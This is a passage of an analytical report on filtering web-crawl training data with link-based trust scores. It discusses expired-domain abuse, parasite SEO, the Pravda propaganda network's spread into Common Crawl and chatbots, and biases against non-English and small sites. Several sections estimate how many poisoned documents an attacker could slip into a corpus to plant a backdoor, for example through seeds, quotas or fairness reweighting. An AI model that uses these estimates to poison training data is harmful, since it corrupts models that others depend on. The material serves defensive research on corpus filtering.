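A link score can also mislead when a site changes hands, because the new owner keeps the links the old one earned. The Hairpin, a women-run magazine site, stopped publishing in 2018, and its domain expired in 2023. According to Search Engine Journal, a Serbian DJ bought the domain, filled it with AI-generated articles and put invented men's names on some of the original articles. The buyer told *Wired* that the domain's reputation was the reason for the purchase. Google later removed the site from its index.

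Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against expired domain abuse, which means reusing an expired domain mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little value to users. The policy is still in force. Google's examples include casino content on the former site of an elementary school and medical products on the former site of a charity. The policy might not cover someone poisoning training data who published well-written pages and had no interest in rankings.

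Some older defences made lapsed domains more attractive. Farooq notes that certain search engines rank older domains higher, on the theory that spam sites don't last long. A buyer of an old domain benefits from its age as well as its links.

Organisations can also lose control of part of a domain. A university might create a subdomain for a conference, host it with an outside service and later cancel the service without deleting the subdomain. If a stranger takes over the abandoned space, their pages appear under the university's name. The damage depends on how the developer groups sites. In a host graph, the stranger inherits only the links to that subdomain, but in a domain graph the pages get the trust of the university's whole domain.

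### Rented space on reputable sites

Spammers can also pay to publish on a site that already ranks well, which marketers call parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). One of Google's examples is a medical site with a page about the "best casinos" that an outside advertiser supplied. Parasite SEO breaks the assumption that every page on a host deserves the host's reputation. Google relies on a version of this assumption, because it generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its domain.

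Also in March 2024, Google announced a policy against this. It widened the policy that November, and publishers objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). Newspapers commonly earn income from sponsored sections and from affiliate reviews, which earn a commission on sales. A manual penalty could remove such a section from search results almost overnight.

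In November 2025, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a law that regulates the largest online platforms, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. A breach of the act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Google called the investigation misguided in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* and noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. By May 2026, Google had offered changes to its site reputation abuse policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026).

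Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual penalties stopped affecting searchers in the European Economic Area on 30 August 2026. Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site so that, over time, the section ranks on its own. The penalties still apply outside the area. The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the change and said the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new policy.

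Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, distinguishes a penalty, which pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, from separation, which only removes the advantage the page got from its host.

Separation is the better model for a corpus builder because nobody has to decide whether a section is spam. A rented section would get trust only from links to that section. But this needs a graph with nodes smaller than a host, and somebody has to find the sections. Google's human reviewers look at whether a section matches the design and quality of the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. A program could easily check for copies, as corpus builders already do when they remove duplicates. But if they keep the copy on the most trusted host, they may keep the one in the rented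 section.

Google's policy doesn't treat forums, comment sections or press-release services as abuse, and it allows newspapers to republish one another's articles. These exceptions are sensible for a search engine, but they matter for poisoning because they all cover text that the host's owner didn't write.

### Google still measures distance from good sites

The US Department of Justice published notes of a *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* as an exhibit in the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. The notes describe PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source" and as an input to Google's quality score. That sounds much more like TrustRank than like the original PageRank, which had no known good sources. It suggests that Google still found seeded link scores useful two decades after researchers proposed them.

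However, links are only one of the signals Google uses. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* (2025) quotes the court's finding that "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself". Search marketers disagree about whether "most" refers to the number of signals or to their weight. Kim also described signals based on how long people stay on a page after clicking a result, and a popularity signal that uses data from the Chrome browser. Developers who start from Common Crawl don't have such data, so a seeded link score might work less well for them than for Google.

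Even with these resources, search engines haven't solved the problem. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to have more affiliate links and showed signs of lower text quality. Changes to the search engines reduced the spam, but usually only for a while. Product reviews are among the most profitable targets for spammers, so search results for other subjects may well be better. The study also ended before Google introduced new policies in March 2024.

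Google appealed a court order to give certain competitors data that include a spam score for each page in its index. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reproduces part of an affidavit by Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity", Reid wrote, and added that spammers commonly buy or hack legitimate websites. With the scores, they could choose to buy or hack sites that Google considers low-risk.

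Google has a commercial interest in keeping this data from competitors, but the argument is plausible and applies directly to corpus filters. Even if a developer kept the seed list secret, an attacker could guess likely seeds and compute rough trust scores from Common Crawl's public graph.

### Marketers look up Common Crawl's scores

Some marketers already use the public scores to judge how visible a site might be to AI models. In *The Hidden Authority Signal* (2026), Yesilyurt, the SEO consultant who built the free lookup tool, reports scanning expired domains for good positions in Common Crawl's rankings and saving a few with "decent" positions for experiments. The article gives no figures and doesn't suggest any intention to poison a model, but a poisoner could use the same kind of search to find the expired domains with the most link credit.

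Common Crawl describes marketers who compare their domain with competitors', track whether new links move it up the crawler's queue, and judge possible link sources by their position in the web's core. These are familiar SEO methods, now applied to a web crawl. Google's spam policies have similarly expanded to cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results.

It is unclear whether a higher Common Crawl rank makes a model more likely to mention a site. Yesilyurt lists this as an open question but ends the same page by calling the rank one of the "cleaner predictors" of AI citations. The most prominent domains rank high in Common Crawl and appear often in chatbot answers, but they also do well in ordinary search, which many chatbots use. Common Crawl cites preliminary results from a marketing company in which pages ranked first on Google had a 46% to 48% chance of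 being cited by an AI system, compared with 19% to 20% for pages ranked tenth. Search rankings could therefore explain much of the correlation between Common Crawl rank and AI citations, without any effect from training data.

The rankings also show that a site can reach the core without anyone recommending its content. In the data for October to December 2025, googleapis.com ranked second and googletagmanager.com fifth in harmonic centrality, because millions of sites load code from them. Wikipedia ranked 14th. Spammers have exploited the same effect on a smaller scale by giving away widgets that contain a link, a practice Google's policies forbid.

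### Wikipedia links to the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news, much of it machine-translated, for readers in more than 80 countries and regions. It is a good test of approximate isolation because researchers have identified many of its domains and counted links to them.

For DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia in all languages. They found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages:

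| Language edition | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |
| 35 other editions | 130 |

Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, an early site of the network. Many of the citing articles were biographies or chronologies of the war in Ukraine. DFRLab suggests that somebody used the sources strategically to shape the historical record, but the counts don't show who added the links or why. Ukrainian articles often covered Russian losses, which Kremlin propagandists would have little reason to promote. Many of the links may come from ordinary editors who needed a source for a local event and didn't recognise the site.

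Legitimate sites other than Wikipedia also link to the network. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported that hundreds of English-language websites did so, from mainstream news outlets to fringe blogs. In most of the links the institute examined, the linking site treated the network as a credible source. This is a particular problem for a filter that uses news sites as seeds. Carragher and colleagues had already found that such seeds raise the scores of unreliable news sites.

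Some links that count as endorsements in a web graph come from people trying to expose a propaganda network. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 153 notes on X that cited Pravda sites. Users write these notes to add context to misleading posts, and about 110 of the 153 provided evidence against a claim.

### What a Wikipedia link is worth

The 1,672 Wikipedia pages that link to Pravda sites are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia, so by one standard approximate isolation holds. But one such link is enough for a Pravda site to receive trust.

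The earlier example of a corpus with 10 billion documents and 178 seeds allows a rough estimate of how many documents the Pravda sites could contribute. Suppose Wikipedia is one of the seeds, links to five million domains and receives no trust from other sites. Suppose also that each of the 162 Pravda sites is a separate domain, and that every domain contributes documents in proportion to its trust. The Pravda sites could then contribute about 230 documents in total if they passed no trust to one another, or about 1,550 if they linked only to one another. Other seeds would probably link to Wikipedia too, which would raise both numbers.

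Weighting by trust would therefore keep the network's share of the corpus very small. A threshold would reduce that share much less. Wikipedia would pass the same trust to each Pravda site as to a village museum it cites, so a threshold low enough to keep the museum would also keep the Pravda sites. Measuring trust by the number of clicks from a seed would work even worse, because every site that Wikipedia cites would be one click away.

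In a host graph, each language edition of Wikipedia is a separate node, so a developer could use only the English edition as a seed. This would pass less trust directly to the network, because nearly four-fifths of Wikipedia's links to it come from the Russian and Ukrainian editions. But the usual remedy for TrustRank's poor coverage of other languages is to add seeds in them. A developer who added Russian Wikipedia to reach honest Russian sites would also send trust to the propaganda sites it cites.

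Google can avoid part of this problem because it sees the tags on Wikipedia's outgoing links. A filter that used Common Crawl's graph would have to delete those links itself, and could no longer use them to find honest sites. If researchers have already mapped a network, blocking its known domains is a better option. Link analysis might then help find domains that the network adds later.

### From the web into the crawl

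DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) examined how much of this material had reached Common Crawl. In November 2024, the entire archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it contained about 40,000.

DFRLab thinks the crawler probably began to treat the domain as more valuable. The growth of about 3,300 pages a month fits this explanation, because the crawler's limit in 2022 for a new or very low-ranking domain was 1,000 pages per crawl. If similar limits still applied, the domain must have risen in the rankings. Links from Wikipedia could have helped, because harmonic centrality rewards a link from a well-connected site and doesn't divide the credit among all the sites it links to. DFRLab didn't test whether they did. The Pravda site also has a sitemap, a file that lists its pages for crawlers, so the crawler can find articles that no other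 site links to.

At two billion pages per crawl, a year of monthly crawls holds about 24 billion pages, or 600,000 for every one of the 40,000 from the English Pravda site. DFRLab is still concerned because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poison documents. The comparison is misleading because those documents made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, which is a different task from teaching a model a political claim. Planted opinions also largely faded after instruction tuning in tests by Graf and colleagues. The network's articles could have more influence on narrow subjects that few other sites cover.

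### From the crawl into a model

DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training, the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network had published most of its articles, so they used older material from other sources:

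| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| News articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Pages without the article text | Not reproduced |
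| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Readable pages | Reproduced almost word for word |

The Russian site shows that thousands of archived pages don't guarantee that a model will learn them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or Llama may have trained on some of them without memorising them, because a model is less likely to remember a text it has seen only once. The RT article, by contrast, had many archived copies, and other websites may have copied it too.

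Common Crawl archived the Glassbridge articles as empty pages because the sites load their text with scripts that its crawler doesn't run. The network's press releases didn't have this problem. They are also a form of rented space, and Google's site reputation policy explicitly permits press-release services.

A link-based filter probably wouldn't have removed the RT article, because a well-known broadcaster has links from all over the web, including from its critics. Yesilyurt cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which RT was the 65th-largest of 15 million sites in the C4 corpus. A developer who doesn't want RT's articles in a corpus has to exclude the site by name.

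### Chatbots rarely repeated the claims

In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Many people took this as evidence that the network had "groomed" AI models by flooding the web with propaganda. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, found much less evidence of grooming. It tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 13 questions, each asked four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers.

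Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Eight percent of answers cited a Pravda site, and almost all of those came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports.

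The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites responded to narrow questions, many of which closely matched stories found only on those sites. When a chatbot searches the web for such a story, it may find few other sources. Broad questions about false claims that journalists had debunked produced no Pravda citations. If the network had changed the models more generally, the researchers would have expected citations across all kinds of questions.

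This is good evidence against the more alarming accounts, but both explanations can be true. A propaganda network can deliberately fill a data void by inventing a story so obscure that nobody else writes about it. The researchers acknowledge that people can create such voids. Their test was also small and used only English questions.

More importantly for training data, the chatbots could search the web, so a Pravda citation doesn't show that the model had learned anything from the network during training. The test took place in April 2025, only a few months after Common Crawl began archiving the English site in large numbers. Later crawls may have added far more of its articles to training data.

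## Which legitimate sites a link-based filter would remove

A filter based on link trust could remove legitimate sites, many of which have hardly any inbound links. It could also keep some propaganda, because Wikipedia and news outlets have linked to the Pravda network. No study has measured which sites TrustRank or spam mass would remove from a pretraining corpus, but researchers have studied which countries and languages attract links and have audited the text filters that developers already use. Those filters also remove legitimate sites, so it is fair to judge link trust by comparison with them.

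### No path from the seeds

A site gets no trust if no chain of links leads to it from a seed. Common Crawl's domain graph for May to July 2026 has a core of 30.0 million domains, about a quarter of the total, in which a chain of links leads from every domain to every other. A single seed in the core therefore gives all of them some trust. Another 74.5 million domains have no outgoing links, and many of these have no text to filter because the crawler never visited them. The other 13.5 million have outgoing links but lie outside the core. Some of these presumably link to the core but can't be reached from it, so seeds in the core give them no trust. Common Crawl doesn't say how many of the 13.5 million are in this position.

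Links can be distributed very unequally among a single country's sites. According to *Evolution of the Chilean Web* (2013), fewer than 15% of the Chilean sites crawled in 2007 received all the links between sites, and the inequality had grown every year since 2001. Possible explanations in the study are that most new sites aren't worth linking to, that their owners don't try to get links, or that new sites appear faster than existing ones can link to them. A link filter can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first is a good reason to exclude a site.

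### Few links because of country or language

In *Search Engine Coverage Bias*, Vaughan and Thelwall (2004) tested whether search engines favoured American sites. They generated random domain names of up to four letters and kept 521 working commercial sites from the United States, China, Taiwan and Singapore. On average, Google, AltaVista and AllTheWeb covered 83% of the American sites, 61% of the Chinese, 51% of the Taiwanese and 49% of the Singaporean ones. Links seemed to explain much of the gap, since sites with more incoming links had better coverage, and the American advantage disappeared when the researchers divided each site's coverage by its number of links. Language didn't explain it, since the Singaporean sites were in English.

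Vaughan and Thelwall call this a "success-breeds-success effect". Crawlers find new sites through links from sites they already know, and sites tend to link within their own country, so crawlers find new sites sooner in well-covered countries. Vaughan and Zhang (2007), in *Equal representation by search engines?*, found a similar American advantage in a larger sample that also included educational and government sites. Trust would probably spread in the same way, favoring new sites in countries with many seeds.

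Links also favour English pages. Ford and Batson (2011), in *Languages of the World (Wide Web)*, examined several billion of the most important pages known to Google in 2008. English pages made up 38% of the collection but received 79% of the links that non-English pages made to other languages. Pages in smaller languages generally had a larger share of their links going to pages in other languages. On Filipino and Urdu pages, more than 45% of links to other sites led to English pages.

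Linking abroad reduces the trust that a community can hold. If F is the trust flowing into a group of sites without a seed, and a share q of the group's trust leaves through outgoing links, the most the group can hold is

R = α·F / (1 − α·(1 − q))

With α = 0.85 and q = 0.45, this is about 1.6 times F. If an attacker's hosts link only to one another, q is zero and they can hold 5.7 times F. For the same inflow, they could therefore hold more than three times as much trust as an honest community that links freely to the rest of the web.

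Some trust from English seeds would still reach sites in other languages. Ford and Batson found that more than half of the links from English pages to other sites led to pages in other languages, with Chinese and Japanese sites receiving the most. Smaller languages may have benefited much less.

The preference for English persists in more recent data. *Web2Wiki* (2025) searched 2.7 billion pages for links to Wikipedia. More than half of the links led to the English edition, almost ten times as many as to the German one, which came second. Other sites linked to 58% of English articles, compared with 33% of German and 10% of Dutch articles. This gap probably reflects how many people read English more than the quality of the Dutch articles.

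The number of links also varies by type of site. *Mapping the UK Webspace* (2014) found that British academic and government domains received more links per domain than others. *Mapping an Audience Centric World Wide Web* (2016) argues that hyperlink networks, in which a few Western countries are central, don't reflect how people use the web. A local site could have many readers but few links.

### Links the owner did not choose

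Distrust propagation can penalise an honest site because a spammer posted a comment there or hacked one of its pages. It can also penalise a site for a link that was good when the owner made it. Sites that linked to The Hairpin when it was a women's magazine ended up linking to AI-generated articles. If a developer labels the new site as spam, distrust spreads back to all of those sites.

Such changes may be fairly common. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) reports that 801 of the 8,772 vetted Arabic domains found in recent crawls no longer contained detectable Arabic text. Some may have changed language without changing owner, but older links to them may no longer lead to the content people meant to recommend.

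Spam mass has a different weakness, because links from outside the good core raise a site's relative mass. Suppose the spammer in the nine-host web pointed the three farm hosts at C, a legitimate site, instead of at X. C would then have X's former scores, a PageRank of 4.34 and a relative mass of 0.92 with the unscaled core. The filter that removed only X would now remove C. A spammer could use this to get a competitor removed, and a propagandist could use it against a critic. TrustRank is safer in this respect because a link from an untrusted site can't lower the trust of the site it points to.

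### The crawl has already applied a link score

Common Crawl relies on harmonic centrality, so well-linked sites have an advantage before any filter runs. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer, and on the organisation's documents and mailing list. The engineer estimated that about half of the URLs in each monthly crawl had been in an earlier one, partly because domains such as Wikipedia always rank high. The director believed that a crawl ten times as large would be lower in quality because it would include more low-ranked pages.

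Baack argues that this automated way of finding pages makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. The argument is plausible and fits the research on unequal linking, but Baack didn't measure the effect. Another cause is that Common Crawl's crawler runs from the United States, so multilingual sites often show it their English version.

Some languages have very little text in web crawls. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) lists Welsh at 0.0094% of a September 2025 crawl and Maori at 0.0014%. In a crawl of two to three billion pages, about 28,000 to 42,000 would be in Maori. If a few large hosts hold most of those pages, a filter that removed those hosts could remove most of the Maori text from the corpus.

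### What text filters remove

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier used for GPT-3. The classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.

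Each of these effects was modest. Doubling local home values, for example, raised the average score by one percentage point, and all the demographic factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. The classifier also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, so it can't replace a measure of trust.

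*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million English-language sites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Again, topic often mattered more than geography. One set of hand-written rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. The same rules removed 31% of pages from East Asian sites and 26% from Northern European ones.

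One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asian sites as from Northern European ones, although all the pages had already passed another test for English. Some of the removed pages contained translations, and others had foreign names that led the filter to misclassify the page's language. The filters generally removed a slightly smaller share of pages from individuals' sites than from organisations' sites. The hand-written rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

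Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined whom the removed text was about. They found mentions of well-known people in English pages from Common Crawl and applied seven filters. "Post-colonial" in their study includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. These are the shares of mentions that four of the filters removed:

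| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 corpus | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

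The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often, partly because they target sexual content. The quality classifiers removed many more mentions overall and affected men more. However, the people mentioned on a page are usually not its authors, so these results don't show whose writing the filters exclude.

Link-based filters would probably affect different sites than text filters do. Personal sites do slightly better than organisations under most text filters, but they would often do worse under TrustRank, especially if the seeds were universities, companies and government bodies. Shops lose a lot of text to quality filters because their pages consist largely of product names, but a well-known shop could score well on link trust because plenty of sites link to it. East Asian sites may be at a disadvantage under both kinds of filter.

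### Using both filters

Nobody has measured which groups would lose most if a developer used link and text filters together. Lucy and colleagues tested each text filter separately and suggested studying combinations in future work. Ostendorff found only weak correlations between centrality and classifier scores, which suggests that the two kinds of filter would remove largely different pages. If the filters were independent, a link filter that kept 20% of documents and a classifier that kept 10% would together keep 2%.

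Differences between groups would multiply too. Suppose a link filter kept 50% of Northern European pages and 30% of East Asian ones, a ratio of 1.67. In the test by Lucy and colleagues, hand-written rules kept 74% and 69%. Together, the filters would keep 37% and 21%. The ratio would rise only slightly, to 1.79, because most of the gap would come from the link filter.

Combining a link-based filter with a strict quality classifier could tilt a corpus heavily towards news. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top tenth of pages as scored by a classifier trained on Reddit-linked text, 32% of pages from news and media sites survived. Large news organisations also tend to have many links, so a link-based filter would probably favour them too.

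A developer could instead keep any page that passes either filter. This would prevent the losses from compounding, but an attacker would then need to get past only the easier filter.

### Vetting seeds in more languages

A link score can't distinguish an honest new site from an attacker's new site if nobody links to either. Any allowance for poorly linked sites therefore helps both, unless the developer has some other way to tell them apart.

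Vetting more seeds provides that extra information because a person looks at each site. It also has the best evidence. Adding 12 Alibaba hosts to the good core corrected the spam mass of the company's other hosts, and balancing seeds by topic improved TrustRank's results on Swiss sites.

The main problem is the amount of work needed to review sites by hand. For the Arabic project described by Common Crawl, ten native speakers spent about four months judging 30,000 domains, based on 20 sampled articles from each. After further checks, 18,200 domains remained. The annotators judged the quality of the text, which doesn't establish that a site's owner is honest. The original list also came from earlier Common Crawl archives, so it couldn't include sites the crawler had never found.

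A longer seed list reduces the damage from any one bad seed but gives an attacker more seeds to take over. Lengthening the list from 178 seeds to 18,200 would cut what an attacker could contribute through one seed from 56 million documents to about 550,000 in the earlier 10-billion-document corpus, which is still far more than an attacker needs to plant a backdoor.

Baack suggests crowdsourcing to make the crawl more representative. Common Crawl has since launched the Web Languages Project, through which it asks speakers of languages other than English to suggest sites to crawl. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 URLs, and Common Crawl was looking for native speakers to check the contributions in 42 languages. This is a sensible way to find pages to crawl, because a bad suggestion does limited harm. Using the suggestions as trust seeds without checking them would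 be much riskier, since an attacker could suggest their own site.

### Ranking sites within a language or country

A developer could keep the top fifth of sites in each language instead of the top fifth overall. Well-linked English sites would then no longer push out the best-linked sites in Welsh. This would also address the loss of top-level domains that Ostendorff saw when crawling by centrality. But it wouldn't help sites with no trust, because they would all still be tied at zero.

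Ranking by language is probably better than ranking by top-level domain. Only about 15% of the domains in the Arabic project had a country ending, and some of those endings were misleading. Some sites use Montenegro's .me to stand for the Middle East, and television channels use Tuvalu's .tv. Attackers could also register a domain under whichever ending had the lowest threshold.

Language rankings require the attacker to publish in the right language, but machine translation makes this easy, as the Pravda network has shown. Automatic language detection also misses some languages. Of the 42 languages on Common Crawl's review list, its program doesn't recognise seven, including Cornish and Sardinian.

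### Quotas and lower weights

A quota would reserve part of the corpus for sites that receive no trust through links. Fairness aside, this might also improve the model, since text from peripheral hosts produced slightly better models in the WebGraphMix experiments.

Suppose a developer includes 500 million of the five billion available documents from such sites, chosen at random. Each document then has a one in ten chance of inclusion, so an attacker needs about 2,500 documents to get 250 into the corpus. Three new domains could supply these in one crawl under Common Crawl's 2022 limits. If the developer instead chose one domain in ten and took a single document from each, the attacker would need about 2,500 domains. The attack would be much harder, but honest small sites would contribute at most one page each.

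Giving untrusted sites a lower weight has a similar weakness. An attacker can offset the lower weight by generating more pages, but an honest site's owner has no reason to do that. Lower weights therefore work better with a limit on the number of documents per domain.

### Guaranteeing a group's share of PageRank

Researchers have also changed PageRank itself to help groups that receive few links. *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (2020) defines the result as fair if a protected group receives a chosen share of the total score, φ:

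Σ PR(v) = φ

where the sum runs over all nodes v in the group. The survey *FairSNA* (2022) describes two ways to achieve this. One sends more of the random jumps to the disadvantaged group. The other requires every node to divide its own score fairly between the groups.

Later methods are more flexible. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) adjusts the weights of existing links to bring each group closer to its target share. *FairRARI* (2026) can apply several definitions of fairness and guarantees that the scores will meet the chosen one. Someone still has to decide which sites belong to each group and how large each group's share should be.

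These methods could bring back the problem that TrustRank was meant to solve. Suppose a developer guarantees 1% of all trust to a language with 10,000 hosts and distributes it through random jumps to every host in that language. An attacker who adds another 10,000 hosts in the language could receive about half of that trust. If each site contributed documents in proportion to its trust, the attacker would supply about 50 million of the corpus's 10 billion documents.

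Sending the extra jumps only to vetted sites in the language would prevent this, but people would again have to vet those sites. Changing the weights of links is not completely safe either. If only one of a site's 100 links leads to the protected group, a rule that gives the group 10% of the site's score would make that link ten times as valuable. An attacker could obtain such a link by planting a comment.

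### Trust from small independent sites

Marginalia Search, a search engine that tries to find sites written by people, uses a simpler system. According to its *Trust in Ranking* (2026), it starts from a large set of trusted sites, almost all written by humans, and considers only direct links to and from them. These seeds could help personal sites that TrustRank would miss if it started from well-known institutions.

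Marginalia lowers a site's ranking by the following number of points:

| Links with trusted sites | Sites with fewer than 250 documents | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| At least five, in both directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| At least five from trusted sites | 0 | 1 |
| At least five to trusted sites | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than five, in both directions | 5 | 7 |
| Fewer than five from trusted sites | 5 | 8 |
| Fewer than five to trusted sites | 5 | 10 |
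| None | 15 | 25 |

Marginalia's system doesn't remove sites, so an isolated site can still appear if few others match a query. Marginalia reports that far fewer results now come from content farms, but gives no measurements. It acknowledges that the system makes it harder for new sites to get established. It uses the system only for English queries because, it says, the method works poorly across languages.

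Marginalia deliberately lets a new site reduce its penalty by linking to other sites, which it regards as part of participating in the web. But an attacker can add those links too, and five links to trusted sites would reduce a small isolated site's penalty from 15 points to 3. Marginalia keeps its list of trusted sites secret to make this harder, although it got similar results with a public list of personal sites from the technology forum Hacker News, which an attacker could also use.

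A site can avoid the penalty completely only if trusted sites link back to it, which is harder to arrange. If a corpus builder counted only links from trusted sites, attackers could no longer improve their scores by adding their own links, but neither could owners of honest new sites.
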